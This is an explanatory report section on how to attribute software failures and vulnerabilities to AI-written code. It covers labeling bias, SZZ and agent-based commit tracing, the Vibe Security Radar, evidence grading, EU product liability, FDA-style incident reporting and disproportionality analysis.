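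(650 − 0.05 × 2,000) / 0.55 = 1,000 changes

(19 − 0.05 × 50) / 0.55 = 30 failures

The formula needs values of *c* and *f* for the firm's own code, since published values may not apply to it. The firm can estimate *f* by running the classifier on code written before it had AI tools. To estimate *c*, it needs changes that it knows AI wrote, including ones that people edited afterward. If the classifier performs near chance, *c* and *f* are almost equal and the formula divides by nearly zero, so no correction can make the estimate reliable.

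Reading the code is rarely enough to establish who wrote the changes in the sample. Ghaleb read the 40 "human" pull requests that the classifier scored as most like AI work. Fourteen included a disclosure of AI use, but 10 remained inconclusive. The firm would do better to check saved sessions and the AI vendor's usage logs, and to ask the developers. Occupational health researchers similarly compare workers' reports of night shifts with employment records, though *Advice on better utilization of validation data to adjust odds ratios* (Burstyn and Luta, 2025) calls such studies "rare and sorely needed".

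### When the bias runs the other way

Labeling errors can also exaggerate or reverse the difference between AI-written and human-written work. The table shows what the firm would see in several cases, all with a true ratio of 1.5.

| Labeling error | Labeled AI-written | Everything else | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of AI-written changes missed at random | 600 changes, 18 failures | 1,400 changes, 32 failures | 1.31 |
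| The same, plus false labels on 50 fragile human-written changes | 650 changes, 23 failures | 1,350 changes, 27 failures | 1.77 |
| Only the AI tool with more failures leaves traces | 500 changes, 20 failures | 1,500 changes, 30 failures | 2.00 |
| Only the AI tool with fewer failures leaves traces | 500 changes, 10 failures | 1,500 changes, 40 failures | 0.75 |
| 40% missed, but engineers find all AI authorship after a failure | 600 changes, 30 failures | 1,400 changes, 20 failures | 3.50 |

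In the second row, the 50 human-written changes that the classifier wrongly flags fail 10% of the time. This could happen if the classifier flags unusual code and unusual code breaks more often. There is some evidence that classifiers flag unusual code. When Orel and colleagues tested detectors on human-written and AI-written code, every sample that all the detectors got wrong was human-written, and the researchers think these samples fell outside the typical patterns in the training data. Xu and colleagues found that the false-alarm rate in the worst programming language was about ten times the average.

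The next two rows assume that two AI tools each wrote 500 changes, one with a failure rate of 4% and the other 2%. Uneven labeling is likely in practice, since Claude Code leaves many traces in commits and Codex very few. The type of trace can also depend on the type of work. Khosravani and Mockus found that 45% of the agent Devin's pull requests with a recognizable type added features and 27% fixed bugs, compared with 21% and 46% for the commits it made directly. A firm should therefore calculate *c* and the failure rate separately for each tool, and where possible for each type of task.

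The last row shows the easiest mistake to make. After an outage, engineers search old chats and ask colleagues whether AI wrote the faulty change, but nobody does this for changes that still work. The firm then moves 12 failures into the AI group without moving the 400 unlabeled changes that also belong there. This would produce a ratio of 2.33 even if AI-written and human-written changes failed equally often. *Scientific Opinion of the PPR Panel on the follow‐up of the findings*, a review of research on pesticides and health, describes a similar bias in studies that rely on memory. People who are ill may be more likely than healthy people to recall a past exposure, which exaggerates its apparent link to the disease.

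To avoid this, the firm should search just as hard for AI authorship in a random sample of changes that did not fail. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* shows how to calculate error rates separately for cases with and without the outcome. Here, that means calculating one pair of *c* and *f* for changes that failed and another for changes that did not. Ideally, the people checking authorship would not know which changes failed.

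## Tracing one failure to the change that introduced it

An author class belongs to a change, so it doesn't help explain a failure until someone has found the change that introduced the defect. Investigators usually start with the failure and find the fix, the later change that repaired the defect. Then they list the lines that the fix altered and look up which earlier change last touched them. That earlier change is the likely inducing change, and they look up or estimate its author class.

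Programs that link failures to fixes in bulk are error-prone. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) cites earlier research in which half of the commits that a standard method identified as bug fixes were not, mainly because developers had filed improvements as bugs. The method also missed about a fifth of the real fixes. After a single large outage, engineers normally know what they did to end it. But restarting a system or adding capacity doesn't change the faulty lines of code, so the investigator needs to use the permanent fix instead.

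### The SZZ algorithm on a short code history

The standard way to automate the rest of the search is the SZZ algorithm, which Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005. Suppose the invented firm runs an online shop and promises free shipping on orders of $50 or more. The table shows the history of one line of the shop's code.

| Date | Commit | Author class | What it did | The line afterward |
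|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | A | AI-written | Added free shipping | `if total > 50:` |
| May 12 | B | Human-written | Renamed a variable | `if order_total > 50:` |
| September 20 | C | Human-written | Fixed the defect | `if order_total >= 50:` |

Commit A has the defect, because an order of exactly $50 doesn't get free shipping. Few orders come to exactly $50, so nobody complains until September.

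SZZ begins with the fix, commit C, and lists the lines that C deleted or modified, in this case only one. It then runs git's "blame" command on that line in the version just before the fix, which returns commit B, the last one to touch the line. Finally, it discards candidates that cannot be responsible, such as commits made after the customer's complaint. B is older than the complaint, so SZZ reports it as the inducing change. The firm's records show that a person wrote B, but both the commit and the author class are wrong.

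Renaming a variable is a form of refactoring, or restructuring code without changing what it does. Later versions of SZZ try to skip refactoring and changes to formatting or comments. A version that recognized the renaming would trace the line back to commit A and find that AI wrote it.

This kind of error usually shifts responsibility to newer changes. In the example, it shifts responsibility away from the AI tool. But if people wrote a firm's old code and AI agents now tidy it up, the same error attributes old human mistakes to AI. This will probably happen more often as AI takes on more of this work.

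### Defects that blame cannot trace

Now suppose the shop's code never checked whether an order had been cancelled, and the fix adds two lines that do. The fix deletes nothing, so SZZ has no line to blame. *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the Linux kernel in which 17% of fixes deleted or modified no lines. In another 7%, the inducing change was in the history of a file the fix didn't touch. Blame also fails when the inducing change only deleted lines, because those lines are no longer there to trace. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* gives the example of a Linux commit that removed a setup call from an audio driver.

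A fault can also come from several changes. In *SZZBench*, Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) built 279 small artificial code histories with known answers to find out where SZZ tools go wrong. In one, two commits each wrote part of a faulty condition on the same line, and line-by-line blame found only the second. A tool that traced each symbol separately found both. But when a fix changed `return locked` to `return !locked`, it inserted a symbol without deleting one, so the tool again had nothing to trace. Overall, the tool got 31 histories right that its line-by-line equivalent got wrong, and got 23 wrong that the equivalent got right.

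Higo and colleagues tested nine configurations of four tools, and none passed any of the 17 histories in which the defect came from missing or deleted code. The histories were artificial, so they don't measure how often such defects occur in practice, but the results show that switching to another of these tools wouldn't help. If an AI tool wrote one part of a faulty condition and a person wrote the other, the firm should record the failure's author class as mixed.

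Some defects begin before anyone writes code. If a manager asked an AI tool for free shipping on orders "over $50", then `> 50` was what the manager requested. `git blame` would still lead to an AI-written line, and only the saved session would show that the mistake was in the request. If the wrong threshold came from a requirements document, the investigator needs that document's history as well. Configuration errors can be even harder to trace, since many firms keep settings outside the code repository, where git has no record of them. Higo and colleagues had to devise their own test cases for faults in configuration files because the research they surveyed did not explicitly cover such faults.

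Bisection can find some of the defects that blame misses. The investigator writes a test that reproduces the failure, runs it on a version halfway between a working one and the broken one, and keeps halving the interval. At 2,000 changes a month, six months of history contains 12,000 changes, which bisection can search in at most 14 tests. Bisection needs a failure that engineers can reproduce and an older version that passed the test. The shipping example has no such version, because nobody got free shipping before commit A. The change that first makes a test fail may also have only exposed an older defect.

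### Error rates and language models

Most measurements of SZZ's accuracy use the Linux kernel, whose developers often add a "Fixes:" line naming the commit that introduced the bug. Three annotators checked 383 of these lines for *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* and found that only about four in five clearly pointed to the cause.

*LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) compares methods for finding the commits that introduced bugs, using 200 Linux fixes. The table shows each method's precision and recall in identifying those commits.

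| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ (2005) | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| LLM4SZZ (2025) | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent (2026) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

*LLM4SZZ* (2025) adds a language model to SZZ to pick out suspicious statements in the fix and assess whether each candidate commit could have introduced the bug. When Risse and Böhme replaced the original model with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5, the F1 score rose only from 0.64 to 0.65.

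Risse and Böhme's own method depends less on blame. They give an AI agent the fix, its commit message and every earlier commit to the files the fix touched. The agent extracts short pieces of text, typically about 20 characters, and searches the commits for them. One fix only added a check for a missing value, so the original SZZ could not have traced it. The agent searched for the name of the function involved and found the commit that had introduced it.

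The method did just as well on 100 fixes published after the model's training data ended, so its performance wasn't simply due to memorized answers. The best combination of agent and model scored 0.86 on these fixes and cost $0.38 per fix. The method scored lower, at 0.65, on Apache Software Foundation projects.

The agent chose the wrong commit for 13 of the 100 recent fixes. In four cases, the true inducing change was in a file that the fix had not touched, so the agent never saw it. In three others, Risse and Böhme doubted the developers' label. Lyu and colleagues let their agent search the whole repository. On Linux, it found 43% of the inducing changes that were in files the fix had not touched, but on Apache projects it found only 19%. In 35 of the 50 errors they examined, the agent had stopped at a related commit instead of going back to the original one. It had reported high confidence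 in 40 of the 50, so an investigator can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check. Both studies used models from 2025, and current ones may do better.

SZZ's settings also affect its output. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites research in which changing only the algorithm for comparing two versions of a file altered SZZ's output for 6% to 13% of fixes. An investigator should therefore save the tool's version and settings with the result.

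At the invented firm, these errors affect the totals less than they affect individual cases. AI wrote the faulty part in 30 of the firm's 50 monthly failures. Suppose a tool finds the right commit 82% of the time and otherwise picks one at random from a pool that is half AI-written. It will attribute about 29 failures to AI, and the rate ratio will fall from 1.5 to 1.39. With the original SZZ's precision of 49%, the ratio would be 1.22, but the tool would choose the wrong commit for about 25 of the 50 failures. That is too many if a contract or someone's job depends on the result for a single failure. In practice, wrongly chosen commits also tend to be newer ones, so the ratio could rise instead if AI wrote most of those.

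### How the Vibe Security Radar traces vulnerabilities

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a project of a university security laboratory, applies the whole procedure to public software. It looks for vulnerabilities that AI coding tools introduced, in five main steps:

1. It collects advisories, which are public notices about vulnerabilities, from several databases. Many have a CVE number, an identifier in the main public catalog of vulnerabilities.
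2. It looks for the commit that fixed each vulnerability, first through links in the advisory and then by searching GitHub.
3. It copies the project's code and runs an SZZ-style blame on the files that matter for the vulnerability. If blame leads to a squash merge, it asks GitHub for the original commits.
4. It checks each candidate commit for signs of an AI tool, such as trailers, bot email addresses and fixed text in the message. It ignores bots that only do routine jobs such as updating software libraries.
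5. If it finds a sign of AI, a language model studies the fix to work out the cause of the vulnerability and then judges whether the AI-marked commit introduced it.

Vibe Security Radar's developers have replaced the last step, a vote among three models, with a single AI investigator that can read the repository, according to the project's developer notes. Georgia Tech SSLab's project description reports that a first screening is right about 80% of the time, and that the investigator then has up to 50 tool calls to examine each remaining case.

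The dashboard's count runs from May 1, 2025 to March 24, 2026. By then the Radar had scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, 43 of them rated high or critical. Only about 11,200 of the advisories (24%) had a usable fix, and the procedure can't trace the others. It also can't trace vulnerabilities in closed-source software. The 78 cases are 0.17% of all advisories scanned but 0.7% of those the Radar could trace.

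The Radar depends on tools signing their work, so neither percentage measures AI's share of vulnerabilities. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* reports that Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 cases in March 2026 and GitHub Copilot for four. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the project's founder, Hanqing Zhao, says Claude Code leads mostly because it "always leaves a signature", while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. The counts therefore don't show which tool is safer. The model check can remove false matches, but it doesn't correct this bias because it never examines commits without a signature.

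Zhao estimates the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. His main example is OpenClaw, a project that relies heavily on AI-written code and has more than 300 advisories. Its developers removed most of the AI signatures, and the Radar could confirm only about 20 cases. This supports the claim that many cases are missing, but one unusual project is weak evidence that the true number is five to ten times higher.

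He also argues that a count this low would mean AI-written code is implausibly safe, given that Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub. Missing signatures probably explain part of the low count. Timing explains another part, because many vulnerabilities disclosed in this period were presumably in code older than the tools, and much of the AI-written code had been in use for only a few months.

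### Grading the evidence for one case

An investigator often has evidence of what caused a failure but no proof. Doctors who assess suspected drug side effects have the same difficulty, and grade each case. The WHO-UMC system, from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, has six categories: certain, probable, possible, unlikely, conditional (waiting for more data) and unassessable. An assessor considers whether the timing fits, whether another illness or drug could explain the event, whether the patient improved after stopping the drug and whether the problem returned when the patient took it again.

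The table adapts five of these categories to the claim that AI wrote the faulty part. The claim links the failure to a change, and that change to an AI tool.

| Grade | Evidence that the change introduced the defect | Evidence that AI wrote the faulty part |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Engineers reproduce the failure, and it disappears when they undo only this change | A line-level record made at the time attributes the faulty lines to AI, and the edit history shows no later human change to the fault |
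| Probable | The fix and the code both point to this change, and no other cause is plausible | A saved session or a commit label points to AI, with little sign of human editing |
| Possible | This change could explain the failure, but so could another | A trailer on a large commit of mixed work, or a classifier's score |
| Unlikely | Another change explains the failure better | Records show that a person typed the faulty lines, or the lines are older than the firm's AI tools |
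| Unassessable | No fix, no history or no access to them | No record, or records that contradict each other |

A case gets the weaker of the grades for its two links. In the shipping example, engineers can place a test order for $50, correct only the comparison and place the order again. If a line-level record for commit A also survives, the case is certain. Most of the Radar's cases would be probable at best, because a trailer doesn't show who wrote the faulty line.

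Engineers can restore a faulty change on a test copy of the software as often as they like, whereas doctors seldom give a patient a suspect drug a second time because doing so can be dangerous.

The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, uses points instead. Ten questions produce a total between −4 and 13. A score of 9 or more makes the drug a definite cause of the reaction, 5 to 8 a probable cause, 1 to 4 a possible one, and 0 or less a doubtful one. Points make assessors more consistent, but the scale would work badly for software. It gives two points if the reaction came after the drug, and no points for an answer of "unknown". Applied to software, the first rule would make every change merged before an outage a "possible" cause, even if the investigator knew nothing else about it. Missing records would also lower the score, as though they were evidence that AI was not involved, a problem that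 the separate "unassessable" grade avoids.

Even a grade of "certain" doesn't establish that AI authorship caused the failure. Judging whether it did requires estimating the probability of causation, which depends on failure rates across many changes.

### Other ways AI can be involved

Two disputes in 2026 were partly about what counts as AI being "involved" in an outage. On March 5, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for about six hours, and the company blamed a faulty software deployment. The Financial Times then reported that an internal briefing note about a series of incidents listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the contributing factors. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It said that in that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

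The note and the reply are compatible if "assisted" includes advice. A line-level record would correctly label the engineer's change as human-written, and an analysis based on author class would attribute the incident to a human. Evidence of the AI's role would be in the engineer's session with the tool. Outsiders have neither the sessions nor the code history, so they can't assess the claim.

AI's role was less direct in the November 2026 outages at the US National Security Agency (NSA) and several large banks. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, that the outages were linked to the botched installation of patches for flaws that AI had discovered. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress much the same. In public,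 most of the organizations hit that week blamed system upgrades that had gone wrong. Administration officials maintained that the outages were not connected.

An upgrade that went wrong could well have been a hurried patch, and there were more flaws to patch than before. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 2,500 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities from notable organizations in July, about five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model. But neither Forlini nor Stanciuc reports who wrote the patches that failed.

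An investigator who traced one of these outages would identify the patch as the inducing change. The patch could be classed as human-written even if AI had found the flaw and created the urgency. The original flaw might be years old and human-written too. Counting the outages that would not have happened without AI gives a different result, because attackers might have used the unpatched flaws to cause worse outages. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance made this argument to Forlini, comparing the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, called them "a failure of implementation", in which the person approving a patch sees the AI's recommendation but not the systems the patch affects.

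A firm can distinguish these cases by recording AI's role separately from the author class. It could note whether AI wrote the faulty part, advised the person who wrote it, found the flaw that prompted the change, or approved or installed the change.

### What proof EU law asks for

When a failure injures someone, a court may have to decide the case with incomplete evidence. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026, also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data they do not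 use professionally, so a shop cannot claim for sales lost in an outage.

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless or that AI wrote the faulty part. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product whether people or AI wrote its code.

Two sets of rules help claimants who can't inspect the software. If a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. Code history, test results and authorship records could all be relevant.

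The other rules have courts presume what a claimant can't fully prove. A court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use. It must presume that the defect caused the damage if the product was defective and the damage is typical of such a defect.

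The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but, because of technical complexity, still faces excessive difficulty proving it after disclosure. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, but it may need the same evidence that an investigator would use to trace the failure, possibly many years later. The right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A firm that deletes its build and test records after a year or two could be unable to answer a claim about a defect that stayed hidden for longer.

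## Collecting failure reports and screening them for patterns

Tracing explains one failure at a time. If a coding model tends to leave out the same security check, people probably won't notice the pattern until someone collects reports of many failures in a common format and compares them. Medical device regulators have done this since at least the 1980s. Anyone designing a similar system for AI-written work can learn from their rules and from the gaps in their data.

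### How device reporting works in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers, importers and care facilities to report certain events. The table lists the main duties from the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*.

| Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline after learning of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
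| Manufacturer | Events that call for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Malfunctions of the same kind | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
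| Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer | 10 working days |

A manufacturer must report when its device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury, so it can't wait for proof. It must also report some malfunctions that hurt nobody. Hospitals may report malfunctions but don't have to. Manufacturers therefore have to keep a file of written, electronic and spoken complaints and check whether each one describes a reportable event.

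The FDA receives more than two million medical device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. It has published them since 1999 in the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database, and planned to publish the same data in a newer system in 2026.

The FDA uses a unique device identifier, a code with two parts, to connect a report to a product. The FDA's *UDI Basics* explains that the fixed part identifies the company and the model or version of the device. The variable part can give the lot, the serial number and the dates of manufacture and expiration. The definition of a lot in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, covers devices of a single type or "software version" that a company made under essentially the same conditions. If one device in a lot is faulty, the manufacturer knows which others to check.

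The FDA warns in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* that these reports are not intended for evaluating rates of adverse events or changes in those rates. It gives two reasons in *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*: people may not report every event, and the reports don't show how often each device is used. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* explains that events may go unreported because staff don't realize a device played a part, don't know how to report it, or work where reporting is not the custom. A device could have many reports because it is unsafe, widely used, or made by an unusually conscientious manufacturer.

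### What the reports on AI-enabled devices leave out

MAUDE includes reports on devices that contain AI, such as software that analyzes medical scans. These devices differ from software that AI wrote, but in both cases an investigator has to decide whether AI contributed to an event. MAUDE reports seldom contain enough information to tell.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that could be linked to AI-enabled devices. Basic facts were missing from these reports more often than from reports on devices in general.

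| Missing information | AI-enabled devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Filling in these fields would not be enough, because MAUDE classifies events only as malfunctions, injuries or deaths. These categories don't separate faults in the AI from other device faults or from user mistakes. In one case, software that analyzes blood flow in the heart missed a patient's disease, and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer found that a human analyst had made the mistake, but the database still lists the event as an injury involving the device. Both people who died in the sample used a blood glucose meter, but neither report gave any reason to think the meter was involved.

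The number of reports was no better a guide to risk. Two products, the glucose meter and a system that identifies microbes, accounted for 594 of the 943 reports, and some of the meter's "malfunctions" were user errors, such as expired test strips. A hospital monitoring system had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

Reading the descriptions helps, but it may show that the problem lies outside the algorithm. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes a study of 266 MAUDE events involving AI. In 82% of them, the problem was in acquiring the data the AI needed, while only 11% involved problems with the device, including its algorithm.

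Some serious defects never appear in the reports. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled by their manufacturers. The median time from authorization to recall was 458 days. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found neither a MAUDE report nor a safety notice in the 18 European countries they searched. They matched records by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some. Still, an analyst who relied on those records would have had no warning of about half the recalls.

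Uninformative reports may still be worth following up. Ren and colleagues found 18 devices with an event coded as "insufficient information", and manufacturers recalled nine of them. The adjusted hazard ratio for recall was 3.1 (95% interval 0.9 to 12.9), so the association is uncertain.

### A reporting system for AI-written work

A company could adapt the device rules with few changes. The developer of the software takes the manufacturer's role, a reseller the importer's, and a business customer the hospital's. The company first has to decide which events people must report:

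- a failure that caused serious harm, such as an injury, a data breach or a long outage, within a few days
- any other failure that users noticed, in a monthly batch
- a near miss, meaning a defect in released work that someone found before it did any harm, if it could have caused serious harm

Suppose an engineer at the invented firm notices that any logged-in customer can open other customers' invoices by changing a number in the web address. According to the access logs, nobody has done so. This is a near miss, and it reveals as much about the defect as a breach would have. A defect that testers catch before release doesn't count as a near miss, because it was never in use.

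Near misses should be analyzed separately from failures, because the number people find depends on how hard they look. If a firm distrusts AI-written code and reviews it twice as often after release, the firm will probably report more near misses in that code even if it is no worse than its other code.

The table lists the fields that a report needs.

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Dates of release, first failure and discovery | To calculate latency |
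| What happened, and who was affected | To judge severity |
| Type of fault, from a fixed list | To compare reports with each other |
| Product, version and build number | To find other copies of the faulty product, as a device identifier does |
| The inducing change, once someone has traced it, and the grade of the evidence | To separate firm findings from guesses |
| Author class, coding tool and exact model version | To find other work from the same source, as a lot number does |
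| Any other role AI played, such as advice, review or installation | To keep these cases apart from AI-written faults |
| How someone found the defect | To separate failures from near misses |
| Number of users or hours in use | To measure exposure |

For each empty field, the form should make the reporter choose between "unknown", "not yet checked" and "not applicable". An analyst could then tell whether a missing author class means that no record survives or that nobody has looked for one.

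It is easy to leave the exact model version out of a failure report. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 device databases and found that most don't mark which devices contain AI and that links to particular versions are unreliable. Versions also change often. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of AI-enabled radiology devices had received software updates. Vendors of coding models also release new versions, sometimes under the same product name.

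The company should require a report for every qualifying failure, because if people report only the failures in which they suspect AI, the reports will reflect their suspicions. The author class can be left blank at first and filled in by the investigator after tracing the failure. If the recorded cause turns out to be wrong, someone has to correct the record, which apparently did not happen with the heart software.

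The fault type assigned to each report also needs checking. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a language model assigned new codes to 1,841 reports on AI-enabled devices without seeing the manufacturers' codes. Human reviewers then judged about 90 reports in which the model and the manufacturer had disagreed on at least one code. Excluding ties, the reviewers preferred the model's choice 88% of the time for the type of event and 74% of the time for the type of problem.

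These differences can change the apparent pattern. The most common problem after incorrect results was poor image quality according to the manufacturers, but defective components according to the model. Many of those reports described a broken ultrasound probe that spoiled the image, so the manufacturers had recorded the symptom and the model had recorded the cause. In a system for AI-written work, whoever assigns the fault type should not know the author class. Otherwise, a coder who expects AI to write insecure code might classify ambiguous failures as security flaws more often when AI wrote the code.

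### Disproportionality analysis

Drug safety analysts also have many reports but no reliable count of the people exposed. They often use disproportionality analysis, which tests whether one kind of problem makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one product. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* argues that people who monitor medical algorithms can learn from drug safety more generally.

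Suppose several companies pool their failure reports, and 1,000 of the reports have a known author class. In 200 of these, AI probably or certainly wrote the faulty part. An analyst wants to know whether authorization flaws, which let people do things they don't have permission to do, are unusually common among the 200.

| | Authorization flaws | Other failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-linked reports | 30 | 170 | 200 |
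| Other reports | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of authorization flaws among AI-linked reports by their share among the others:

(30 / 200) / (40 / 800) = 0.15 / 0.05 = 3.0

The reporting odds ratio compares odds instead of shares. There are 30 authorization flaws to 170 other failures in the first row, and 40 to 760 in the second:

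(30 / 170) / (40 / 760) = 3.35

The chi-squared statistic measures how far the table departs from what the analyst would expect if the type of failure had nothing to do with authorship. Authorization flaws are 7% of all reports, so the expected number among 200 AI-linked reports is 14, not 30. For each of the four inner cells, the analyst squares the difference between the observed and expected numbers and divides by the expected number. The sum is

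18.3 + 1.4 + 4.6 + 0.3 = 24.6

If there were no association, chance would produce a value above 3.84 only about one time in 20.

Under a common rule in drug safety, a combination counts as a signal if it has at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4. Another rule requires the entire 95% interval for the reporting odds ratio to be above 1. The interval here runs from 2.0 to 5.5, and the authorization flaws pass both tests. An analyst who screens dozens of fault types should still expect an occasional false signal.

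Small counts can also pass. Suppose three AI-linked reports and one other report concern time-zone errors. The PRR is 12 and chi-squared is 7.6, but a single extra report among the others would cut the PRR to about 6. Shrinkage reduces this problem by pulling ratios based on few reports toward 1. One common method compares the observed number *O* with the expected number *E*, adding a half to each:

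(*O* + 0.5) / (*E* + 0.5)

For the time-zone errors, *E* is 0.8, and shrinkage lowers the ratio from 3.75 to 2.7. The 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 6.2, so there is no signal. For the authorization flaws, the ratio hardly changes, from 2.14 to 2.10, and the interval runs from 1.4 to 2.9. (These ratios are lower than the PRR because the expected number is based on all the reports, including the AI-linked ones.)

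### The ratio compares mixes of failures, not failure rates

A PRR of 3 means that authorization flaws make up three times as large a share of AI-linked reports as of other reports. It doesn't mean that AI-written work has three times as many authorization flaws per change. The same table is compatible with very different rates, depending on how much work AI wrote:

| Changes in use | Authorization flaws per 1,000 AI-written changes | Per 1,000 human-written changes | Rate ratio |
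|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 AI-written, 10,000 human-written | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 2,000 AI-written, 18,000 human-written | 15 | 2.2 | 6.75 |

In the first case, AI-written work has fewer authorization flaws than human-written work. They stand out only because it has even fewer failures of other kinds. If people report both kinds of work equally well and both have been in use for the same time, then

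rate ratio for one type of failure = PRR × rate ratio for all failures

The ratio for all failures is 0.25 in the first case and 2.25 in the second, and the reports alone can't show which is correct. The method can also miss a problem that affects every category equally. If AI-written work failed five times as often as human-written work in every category, the mix of failures would be the same for both and every PRR would be 1.

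### Publicity and masking

Publicity can create a signal. Health Canada's *Medical Device Incidents* warns that media coverage, among other factors, can make people more or less likely to report an incident. Suppose engineers reported 15 of the 30 AI-linked authorization flaws only because they had seen a news story about insecure AI-written code. Without the story, there would have been 15 such flaws among 185 AI-linked reports, and the PRR would have been 1.6, below the usual threshold. An analyst can check for this by plotting reports by date and recalculating the PRR using only those from before the story.

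Masking occurs when another product generates so many reports of the same type that it raises their share in the comparison group and hides a signal. For example, if a faulty human-written login library led to 60 more reports of authorization flaws, the comparison group would have 100 such reports out of 860. The PRR would fall from 3.0 to 1.3, although nothing about the AI-written work had changed. Analysts can correct for masking by finding the product behind the surge, counting its reports as one or leaving them out, and recalculating the PRR. The reports on AI-enabled devices would be very vulnerable to masking because two products account for 63% of them.

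### Why one model's work may share faults

A signal can come from many unrelated mistakes or from one mistake that a model makes repeatedly. A model could plausibly repeat a mistake because every copy of a model version has the same learned parameters and tends to respond to similar requests in similar ways. A programmer's repeated mistakes affect only that person's code, but a single model version may write code for thousands of organizations.

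Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested how often AI-written programs fail together. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems, and the researchers kept only those that passed three basic tests. If one program fails *F*<sub>1</sub> of *T* further tests, another fails *F*<sub>2</sub>, and the failures are independent, the expected number of shared failures is

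*F*<sub>1</sub>*F*<sub>2</sub> / *T*

Two programs that each fail 2 of 10 tests should share 0.4 failures on average. If they fail the same two tests, the overlap is three standard deviations above that average.

The average overlap across all pairs was 2.0 standard deviations above expectation on ordinary tests and 3.4 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. About two thirds of pairs shared significantly more failures on ordinary tests than chance would explain. The formula ignores that some tests are harder for every program, which probably explains part of this overlap.

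Programs by the same model shared more failures than programs by different models, but only by about 0.4 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 0.8 on edge cases, so most of the overlap was common to different models. The difference was clearer in the benefit of having three programs vote on each answer. Two correct programs can outvote a faulty one, but voting doesn't help if the programs fail together. Groups that included different models gained 44% of the reliability that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 27% for groups from a single model.

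The researchers also read roughly 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 254 programs were too slow for large inputs, and four of the 12 models had written 209 of them. The strongest models did not make this mistake. On another problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most used the same flawed approach. Failures that look unrelated in a reporting system may likewise have a common cause.

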